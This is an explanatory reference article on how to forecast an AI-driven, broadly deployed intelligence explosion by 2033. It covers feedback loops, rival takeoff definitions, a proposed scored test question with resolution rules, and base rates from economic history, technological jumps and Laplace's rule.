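# Forecasting a broadly deployed intelligence explosion by 2033

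## What a broadly deployed intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months. It depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster or better. The explosion is broadly deployed if most industries and much of government use the resulting systems. Anyone forecasting such an event for the seven years to the end of 2033 therefore has to predict changes in both the pace of AI research and how people outside it work.

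### Good's argument and its gaps

The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

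The premises are hard to fault, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A machine that can design a better successor might design one that is only slightly better, or take a long time to do it. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, improvement would never stop, but the total gain would never reach twice the first. If the gains stayed large but each took ten years, progress would continue but be too slow to call an explosion.

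Both gaps correspond to real concerns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects to Good that ideas may become harder to find and that the loop may run into a bottleneck, a slow or scarce step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. History supports the first objection. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. As an example of a bottleneck, an AI system might write the code for an experiment in a minute, then wait a week for the chips to run it.

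For this reason, Cunningham and fellow economists ask whether AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. Fully automating AI research does not guarantee this. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is much stricter than the ordinary sense. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is less useful. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, found that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to a process that no longer involves humans.

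Current arguments also start earlier than Good's, which began with a machine that already beats everyone at everything. They start with systems that take over a growing share of research tasks while people do the rest, so the acceleration could begin before any machine meets his definition. Good's only prediction about the world outside the laboratory was that the explosion would transform society, and he didn't explain how the machines would get from their designers to everyone else.

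### Three feedback loops and how fast each can turn

AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, by improving chips and their production, or by raising economic output that pays for more of both. The main practical difference between these feedback loops is their generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the successor it helps build.

The software loop covers algorithms, training data and code. Better software makes AI systems more capable, cheaper to run, or both, and a company can use them in its own research almost at once. If this loop alone produces an intelligence explosion, with the stock of chips roughly fixed, the result is called a software-driven intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this case because they estimate that AI could supply far more research labor than the thousands of researchers each leading company employs. They estimate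 that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. That implies about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, which they widen to a range of 2 million to 200 million.

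That calculation applies only once AI systems match expert researchers, and only if such systems cost no more to run than today's. Twenty million mediocre researchers would not be equivalent to twenty million good ones, and even good ones might duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same chips.

Still, the software loop requires no construction. Its slowest steps are experiments and training runs. A training run can take three months or more, although companies can also keep improving a model they have already trained. A few months is therefore a natural guess for the generation time. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a March 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought, of most likely three years of AI progress in one year, and possibly as many as ten. Three years in one only just counts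 as years of progress compressed into months. Faster-than-exponential growth would likely end once the generation time can shrink no further, according to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

The chip loop is slower because it depends on factories. AI already helps engineers design chips, and AI-controlled robots might one day help make them. But a better design adds no computing power until a plant has manufactured the chips and a data centre has installed them, and Chan and colleagues say those manufacturing and construction cycles take years. The loop can still produce large gains. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold. But that growth took forty years, and speed matters as much as the size of the gains for a forecast with a seven-year window.

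In the economic loop, more capable AI raises output, and part of the extra income buys more chips, data and research. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop works at two scales. For a single company, the output is revenue, and they think the loop is clearly under way, though they add that investors still supply most of the money AI laboratories spend. For a whole economy, the output is GDP, and the loop is slower because customers have to find uses for AI, earn money from it and reinvest the proceeds in things that take time to build. Robots would greatly expand this loop. 80,000 Hours cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each lead to growth of about 30% a year, because an economy that can manufacture robots to do the work no longer runs short of workers.

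These differences in speed underlie the main disagreement about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. According to 80,000 Hours, one camp expects the software loop to dominate and produce an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, after which chips and robots drive further progress. The other expects the software loop to contribute little and progress to accelerate gradually through chips and robots over 5 to 20 years. 80,000 Hours says that people with a background in mathematics, philosophy, physics or computer science tend towards the fast view, and economists towards the slow one.

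### Acceleration and deployment are separate questions

The loops also differ in whether they depend on deployment. The software loop can run inside one company that sells nothing, but the economy-wide loop cannot start until AI is in wide use, because its income comes from that use. So in a fast takeoff, deployment comes after the acceleration, if it comes at all, while in a slow takeoff it helps cause the acceleration.

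*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, separates the two questions, which people often merge. It says that capable models may develop still more capable ones, and that *if* that intelligence is then deployed throughout the economy, technology and production may get a tremendous boost. Answering each question yes or no gives four combinations.

| | AI comes into wide use | AI use stays limited |
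|---|---|---|
| **AI progress accelerates sharply** | Broadly deployed intelligence explosion | Acceleration inside laboratories only |
| **AI progress does not accelerate sharply** | Wide use without acceleration | Neither |

The probabilities of the four outcomes must add up to 100%, so anyone who assigns a high probability to a broadly deployed intelligence explosion is also claiming that the other three are unlikely.

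Acceleration could be confined to laboratories if AI systems are good at improving algorithms but not at raising economic output. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of capability narrow and the second broad. The software loop needs only narrow capabilities. AI research is digital work with many clear measures of success, so systems can test a change and learn from the result, whereas in biology this may require a slow and expensive experiment. Cunningham and colleagues call their sharp distinction a strong simplification, and they acknowledge that skill at coding and mathematics would have real, if very uneven, effects on the economy.

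Capable systems could also stay inside laboratories because the rest of the world cannot adopt them quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares technology moving ten times faster, while people do not, to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Regulators, hospital boards and procurement offices would all face that limit. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, expects AI workers to spread far faster than earlier technologies because they could fill existing jobs without any redesign of the workplace. Much of the disagreement about the 2033 date is over which of these views is more accurate. An explosion that began in 2032 might also still be confined to laboratories at the deadline simply because too little time had passed.

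Most important technologies have come into wide use without setting off accelerating progress. 80,000 Hours gives the example of electric lights, which changed daily life but did not start a self-sustaining loop, because a household with enough lamps does not keep buying more. AI could likewise reach every office and ministry while its capabilities kept growing at the rapid but fairly steady pace of recent years. This would be easy to mistake for an intelligence explosion, because the news would be full of adoption figures and new models, but neither would show that AI research was speeding up.

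Neither would happen if capabilities levelled off before AI had become useful enough to spread everywhere. More computing power might stop producing better models, or revenue might be too low to support the next round of investment. Chan and colleagues report a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, though developers already partly overcome that limit with synthetic data and with tasks that a computer can check. Governments could also deliberately hold AI back.

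### The seven years to 2033

By the summer of 2026, AI was doing a good deal of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. These self-reported figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the field advances. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation in September 2026 and found that the feedback loops were still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appeared to be strengthening. The effects were much harder to see outside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in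 which nine in ten reported that AI had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

That last figure gives reason to doubt that anything explosive will reach the whole economy by 2033. Good also forecast that his machine would be built in the twentieth century, and it was not. 80,000 Hours concedes that financial markets do not seem to expect faster growth and that economists remain sceptical. It replies that most economic models treat AI as a tool that complements workers, and that explosive growth is hard to avoid in a model where machines can replace them. If that is right, the dispute is largely about whether and how soon machines will be able to replace people across most work.

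Specialists who have examined the arguments have not been able to dismiss the possibility. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the case for and against, concluded that explosive growth seemed plausible with AI that could broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. METR wrote in July 2026 that an acceleration might fizzle out for lack of data, chips or experiments, but that the evidence for any of these limits was not overwhelming and it could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years, less than the seven years to 2033. This singularity is mathematical, meaning that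 growth becomes infinite in finite time, which no real economy will do. The simulation also assumes these levels of automation, which a forecaster has to predict.

A rough timetable leaves little room for delay. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Suppose, generously, that full automation of AI research follows at the end of 2029. They calculate that the pace of AI progress would then rise tenfold in about a year and a half, assuming central estimates of the returns to research effort and no other bottleneck. That would leave two and a half years, from mid-2031 to the end of 2033, for the resulting systems to spread through most industries and much of government. A two-year delay at any step would use up nearly all of that time.

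## Turning the idea into a question that can be scored

Whether that timetable is fast enough depends on what counts as an intelligence explosion and what counts as wide use. Unless a forecaster defines both in advance, nobody can tell afterwards whether the forecast was right. In one online debate, a blogger gave about 60% odds to an AI-driven surge in GDP growth to well above 10% a year, and perhaps above 100%, but attached no date. A reader asked for a cash bet on something before 2028. The blogger was less sure about that, and instead offered to bet that US GDP would grow at least 10% in at least one of the next fifteen years. When pressed further, the blogger put the chance of such growth by 2029 at probably under 50%. These statements are consistent, but until the two discussed a bet, someone could easily have mistaken the 60% for a forecast about the next few years.

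### Rival definitions

Many apparent disagreements about advanced AI start this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) cites a survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Only the second outcome requires employers to deploy the machines. Framing the same outcome differently can also move the median by ten to fifteen years. Better definitions would not produce agreement, though. The paper notes that colleagues with similar training and the same data often still disagree sharply.

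"Takeoff" also has several meanings. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff will be slow in this sense, because someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds a very powerful one. But doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate of about 3%, so even this slow takeoff may involve the fastest growth in history. Bostrom would classify it as moderate.

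Christiano's test has no deadline, so it gives no answer by 2033 if neither doubling has happened by then. A small difference in growth can also change the result. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* contains a toy calculation in which AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%, which multiplies it by 1.98. That just misses a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If human output also grew by 3% a year, total output would more than double over those four years, and nearly the same takeoff would count as slow.

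Tom Davidson measured takeoff by ability instead. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them. But these shares are hard to observe. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a restaurant owner who designs a new menu to suit machines rather than automating the old one, which makes it unclear what percentage of the old work AI has taken over.

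Definitions of the explosion itself differ just as much. Chan and colleagues mean years of AI progress, and only AI progress, happening in months. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth would take about five weeks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also imagine a tenfold speed-up, with everything one would expect from science and technology by 2125 arriving within ten years. But their speed-up covers all technology and has to last a decade. They also think it could happen without a software feedback loop, even if computing power stopped growing, once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. So someone could accept their claim and still reject the explosion that Chan and colleagues describe.

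The self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues study has no minimum speed, so growth that rose from 10% to 11% a year with outside inputs fixed would count. The acceleration also might not last, since they expect "growth spurts" in which AI rapidly improves some parts of model training and then stalls on the others. Because companies keep buying chips, an observer would need a model to estimate what would have happened without those purchases. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion as they define it, so a forecast shouldn't give the explosion a higher probability than the acceleration.

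In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) equates a software-driven explosion with self-sustaining acceleration and finds that it occurs in 49% of simulations. The simulations test whether recent trends in AI progress are strong enough to sustain this acceleration. They don't include deployment or a deadline, so the 49% is not the chance of a broadly deployed explosion by 2033.

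Some definitions of an "intelligence explosion" cannot be scored. Cunningham and colleagues require infinite capabilities, which no finite measurement could confirm. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and describes growth that outpaces every exponential without reaching infinity. The interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defined an explosion as ending in capabilities "beyond our comprehension", which leaves nothing to measure.

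Converting the definitions to rates makes them easier to compare:

| Definition | What speeds up | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, by Christiano's test | World output | About 19% a year for four years, before any one-year doubling (100%) |
| Years of AI progress in months | AI progress | At ten times today's pace, a year's progress in about five weeks |
| A century of progress in a decade | All science and technology | Ten times the past pace, for ten years |
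| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress with outside inputs fixed | Any increase in the growth rate |
| Infinity in finite time | AI capabilities | No finite rate is enough |

### The test question

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one is tricky, and they leave it to future work. The test question below is therefore this reference's own and not an accepted standard. It asks whether all of the following will have happened by 31 December 2033:

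- A. Within some twelve-month period, AI makes three years of progress at the 2024–2026 pace. That is about 45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.
- B. At least half of US firms report using AI, in answer to the question that the US Census Bureau has asked since November 2025.
- C. World output, after inflation, grows by at least 10% in a calendar year.

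The parts roughly match the targets that Sarma and colleagues distinguish, which are technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. The probability of a yes can't exceed that of the least likely part. Forecasters should still give a number for each part, because two people who both put the whole at 5% may do so for very different reasons. One may doubt that AI research will accelerate, while the other expects it to accelerate but doubts that the economy will respond.

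Part A uses a threefold pace, the minimum that counts as an intelligence explosion. METR used the same multiple in a 2025 pilot study, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, when it asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). A burst of spending or one unusually good model would meet a lower threshold, and a tenfold threshold would miss an explosion that had only begun. For scale, Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8 one ECI point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Part A requires a gain of nearly three times that 16-point gap within a year.

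Part A doesn't specify a cause for the acceleration. An enormous purchase of chips could in principle produce the 45 points, and outsiders would struggle to establish how much AI contributed. A more serious weakness is that the index may stop measuring progress. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so highly that further gains barely show. An explosion would presumably saturate them faster, so the index could go flat just as progress sped up. Epoch AI also can't score a model it has no access to, and Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first.

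METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, would be a worse measure. According to Chan and colleagues, it has doubled about every three months since 2024. Three years at that rate is twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. If a system started the year on tasks that take a person one day, testing its successor would require tasks that take a person well over a decade.

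Part B sets the threshold at half of firms because "broadly deployed" means in use across most industries, and software companies and banks alone could not reach it. The survey question needs to stay the same because a firm with no AI in its main product may still use it for email, so new wording could change its answer even if its behaviour hasn't changed. Reported use can be shallow, which weakens the measure. A plumber who drafts invoices with a chatbot may count the same as an insurer that handles most of its claims with AI. The survey also covers only one country and leaves out government. Firms could pass the threshold in 2029 with ordinary models, long before any explosion. Part B is probably the easiest part to meet, but it excludes a boom that comes only from AI companies and robot factories.

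Part C matters most. At 10% a year, world output doubles in a little over seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Using Christiano's four-year doubling instead would make the deadline almost impossible to meet, because growth would have to take off by the end of 2029, when AI research would have only just been automated even on the generous timetable. In the toy calculation, growth jumps from 7% to 20% two years before the one-year doubling begins. Growth would therefore cross a 10% threshold early in that takeoff, while an ordinary boom would fall far short of it.

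Another reader in the online debate pointed out that a single year's growth can mislead, because output can rebound steeply after collapsing in a crisis. Part C therefore measures growth from the highest earlier year, so a recovery alone doesn't count.

Using economic output as the measure is open to challenge. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* criticizes the practice, though it prefers Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which is software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if everyone who could profit from it used it. But nobody can observe growth in a world without adoption delays, and those delays are part of what a deployment forecast has to predict.

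Output statistics also miss much of what AI might provide. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that generative AI chatbots are worth substantially more to consumers than the revenue they bring in. The statistics can also miss the size of large price falls. If AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone, the basket's cost falls by 45%. If it makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the cost falls by only 50%. AI could also shift military or political power before it affected output at all. So failing part C would not show that nothing important had happened, and the answers to A and B should stay on record separately.

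### Rules for settling the answer

The question needs rules for handling problems with its data. For part A, both scores must come from the same edition of the ECI, because Epoch AI may recalculate old scores when it adds benchmarks. If Epoch AI replaces the ECI, part A uses the successor it names, and the threshold becomes three times the new index's average yearly gain for 2024–2026. Part C uses the International Monetary Fund's series for world output.

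If a source disappears or changes too much to be used, a panel of three judges decides. Before the forecast begins, someone who expects a yes picks one judge, someone who expects a no picks another, and those two judges pick the third. For part A, the panel would decide whether any twelve months brought as much progress as 2024, 2025 and 2026 together. The judges use all figures as they stand on 31 December 2034 and ignore later revisions. The extra year allows for the delay in output statistics, but the events must still happen by the end of 2033.

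A good question about advanced AI specifies a number, a date and a publisher, and covers only things that someone will be able to observe. Testing the question on awkward cases before anyone forecasts also helps. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* suggests defining a "leading lab" as one that has done a training run in the past two years that was within a factor of a hundred of the largest ever at the time. This definition is exact, but it works only while someone keeps a record of the largest runs.

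No single wording captures a vague idea completely. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" and recommends asking several overlapping questions. A forecaster could add questions with thresholds of 30 and 90 ECI points, or of 5% and 20% growth. The answers would still be informative if the main question resolved no, and they would show whether a forecast had missed by a little or a lot.

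If AI makes everyone vastly richer, money won by betting on that outcome is worth less to the winner, so an ordinary bet favours the sceptic. One remedy is for the sceptic to pay the other side at the start and be repaid with interest if the answer is no.

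## Starting from base rates

Before studying AI, a forecaster can give the test question a starting probability using the base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that experts judge more accurately when they add this "outside view" to what they know about the particular case.

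Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so the forecaster has to choose which events count as comparable. This choice often matters more than any calculation that follows. Depending on the events chosen, the probability for the seven years to the end of 2033 ranges from under 1% to 32%.

### Long-run growth

The 10% growth that part C requires has no precedent as a sustained rate. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post that uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. Even the fastest, which ended in 1975, required growth of less than 5% a year. Someone who looks only at recent decades will therefore start with a probability close to zero. But even 2% annual growth was once unprecedented, and on these estimates growth sped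 up for most of two thousand years.

The economist Michael Kremer tested an explanation for this in 1993. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it. For most of history, better techniques also fed more people, who then had more ideas. If growth worked this way, a larger population should grow faster. A reader of *Modeling the human trajectory*, Roodman's essay for a general audience, pointed out that Kremer found this pattern in estimates going back a million years, but that it broke down about two centuries ago. Above a certain income, people stopped using extra output to raise more children.

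Roodman fitted a similar rule to world output since 10,000 BC. In its simplest form, the growth rate equals s × y^B, where y is output and s and B are constants. Growth is steady if B is zero, but if B is above zero, the growth rate rises with output, and output reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. He also added random shocks to allow for events such as an epidemic delaying an invention by centuries. Even with these shocks, the median date for infinity was 2047, and the chance that no explosion ever comes was about one in 10^69. Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally. His readings of it include that output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, and that the human system may collapse.

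The simple rule also implies a growth rate for each year before infinity, equal to 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left. If output becomes infinite in 2047, growth should be almost 9% in 2026, pass 10% in 2029 and reach 13% in 2033, so part C would resolve yes years before the deadline. Actual growth is about 3%. This calculation leaves out the shocks and depreciation in Roodman's full model, but a curve that overstates current growth by a factor of three is a poor guide to the next seven years.

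Earlier curves of this kind failed too. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the curve was more accurate than many professional projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but the actual population fell behind it from about 1993 as birth rates declined.

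The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. His preferred model has three:

| Mode of growth | Time for output to double | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
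| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The figure for industry is the rate at which growth settles in the model after a slow transition, and the world economy has never grown that fast. If the next mode speeds up growth as much as the earlier ones did, output will double about every two weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) expected a doubling time of days.

The timing is much less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted for as much growth as the two before it, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. An alternative model, which adds up four modes, gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, of which only 2032 falls in the forecast window. Hanson tested both models on data up to 1900. The alternative predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred model predicted only 22-fold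 because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. He concluded that anyone who takes the pattern seriously can hardly avoid expecting a dramatic change within a century. Even if such a change were certain, and equally likely in every year of that century, the chance of it falling in a given seven-year window would be only 7%.

All of this rests on poor data. Nobody measured world output in antiquity, so DeLong estimated it from population estimates by assuming a simple link between income and population growth. His figures for before 10,000 BC came from a single source that was already forty years old. Hanson replaced those with genetic estimates, but his series has only 54 points for two million years. It also contains just two changes from one economic mode to another, which is very little to extrapolate from.

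The more serious objection is that growth stopped accelerating. After 1975 the doubling time of world output lengthened again, to 20 years and more. Income per person in the United States, which has long been near the economic frontier, has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising, because if ideas get harder to find, even steady growth needs an exponentially growing population. In the same models, growth accelerates again if extra output leads to extra people, as it once did. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that machines able to replace human labour might remove the biological limit.

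The long-run record is a reason to take explosive growth seriously, but we cannot predict from ancient population estimates when machines will be able to replace people.

### Sudden jumps in technology

Part A requires three years of AI progress within twelve months, and the history of individual technologies is a closer comparison for that. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, compared new records in 38 technological trends with what the earlier trend would have predicted. It measured each jump in years ahead of the earlier trend. For example, suppose a machine's output is 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If the next record, five years later, is 800, that is a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump counts as 95 years.

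*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps that each put a trend at least ten years ahead. Many of these trends were too short or irregular for a jump to mean much. Only ten events, all described in the paper, put a trend more than a century ahead and also broke clearly with what came before. For example, the best explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, before the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times its power. The tallest structures had grown from five metres to thirteen over seven thousand years when the first pyramid was built to 62.5 metres.

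Several of the ten had to cross a threshold before they counted. Aircraft got faster fairly steadily from 1903, but they couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until one could fly 1,600 miles or so without stopping. Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles are similar, because a missile has to be extremely fast to reach another continent. Grace suggests that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

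Jumps were also more common in features that were not the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of overall performance. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years.

The choice of measure can create or remove a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message. That was about two thousand years ahead of the previous trend for short messages, but a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The ECI combines many benchmarks, which should smooth out a leap on any one of them and make part A harder to meet through a single result.

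Grace puts the average rate of these large, clear jumps at about 0.1% per trend per year, or 0.7% over seven years. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, since the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. Neither of the study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate check on 50 technologies, estimated that four would show a large, clear jump at some point, and even that might be too many.

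But part A requires much less than a jump of a century. Three years of progress in one year would put AI only two years ahead of schedule, and the study ignored jumps of less than ten years. A lasting change of pace is closer to what part A describes. Grace noticed that 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, nearly always around the time of a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

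The data contain fifteen trends with a change of pace and fourteen large, clear jumps, so the yearly rates are probably similar, and the chance of a change of pace over seven years is again a little under 1%. The figure is low partly because the data cover long stretches of history when few people were working on the technology. A heavily funded modern field may well change pace more often, although Grace saw no obvious increase in the rate of jumps since 1800.

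### Smooth trends or sudden breaks

Christiano and another AI researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in late 2021 about what this sort of history implies for AI. Christiano, who has argued for a slow takeoff, expects trends to continue growing smoothly until they transform the world. Yudkowsky expects business as usual until the world abruptly starts to end. His favourite precedent is human evolution, in which natural selection operated for hundreds of millions of years before producing a species that took over the planet.

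Yudkowsky also complained that anyone can find a smooth curve afterwards, once they know which curve to draw. Christiano answered that this should make betting easy. If Yudkowsky thought trends broke more often, Christiano could name some trends in advance and they could each state a probability. Yudkowsky was reluctant because he thought near-term trends might continue or break, and he was happy to extrapolate them while they lasted.

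Christiano predicted that nearly all AI profits would come from areas that had been almost as profitable in the recent past, and that nobody would spend $1 billion and then suddenly earn $100 billion a year. He guessed that the value of machine translation would grow by closer to twofold a year than tenfold. Yudkowsky guessed, very tentatively, that AI would kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though he may have meant cars that can drive anywhere.

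The clearest test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025. Christiano first said under 4%, then raised his figure to just under 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had in his revised forecast, so he earned some credit. The result isn't decisive, because an AI that gets good at mathematics faster than expected is still some way from one that breaks every trend at once. Christiano was wrong about how soon AI would win gold, but he had said this could happen well before any massive economic impact.

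The economic evidence favours Christiano. He expects large sums to flow into AI well before it transforms anything, and this investment has happened. An AI safety researcher comparing the two views in an online discussion thought the scale of investment should shift the odds towards the gradual view by only about two to one. Measured capabilities have also improved quickly but fairly regularly, as METR's time horizons show. Neither man's central claim has been tested yet, because both concern what happens when AI can do most of its own research.

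The same researcher gave probabilities for two different kinds of sudden jump. The researcher put about 3% on a small team, with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, taking a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. That estimate requires the team to get there before any better-equipped group, without governments or others holding those groups back. The second kind is a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress. The researcher put that at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any time before AI is vastly superhuman.

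The 10% and 20% are the relevant figures for part A, since two extra years of progress on top of an ordinary year make three. But they have no deadline, so the chance by 2033 must be lower unless full automation is certain by then. They are also one person's judgement, whereas AI Impacts' figures are based on historical counts.

The dispute affects what a forecaster can infer from economic growth before the deadline. If Christiano is right, growth should be rising noticeably by 2030 or 2031 if the answer is going to be yes, so the absence of a rise by then would be strong evidence for no. On Yudkowsky's view, it would be very weak evidence. He might also expect the explosion but still expect part C to fail, since in his scenario there may be no one left to record the growth.

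### Counting the years without an explosion

A different approach ignores other technologies and counts how long people have tried without success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what probability someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if they knew only that it had risen every day so far. He started by treating every daily probability of sunrise from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the sunrises so far.

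The rule also applies to an event that has never happened. After n years without the event, the chance of another year without it is (n+1)/(n+2). If that year also passes without it, the chance for the following year is (n+2)/(n+3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions over m years gives (n+1)/(n+m+1), the chance that the event doesn't happen in that time. The chance that it happens within those m years is therefore m/(n+m+1).

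AI research began as a field in 1956, at a meeting at Dartmouth College. Counting from then gives 70 years without an intelligence explosion, and the chance of one in the next seven years is 7/78, or 9%. Another possible starting point is 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and helped set off the current boom in deep learning. Counting from then gives only 14 years without an intelligence explosion, and the chance rises to 7/22, or 32%.

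The two calculations differ in how many failures they count, not in what they assume about AI. Laplace's rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, and only failures lower that estimate. After 70 failures, this absurd starting assumption has little effect on the result, but after 14 it still affects it considerably. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that the rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of building human-level AI within ten years.

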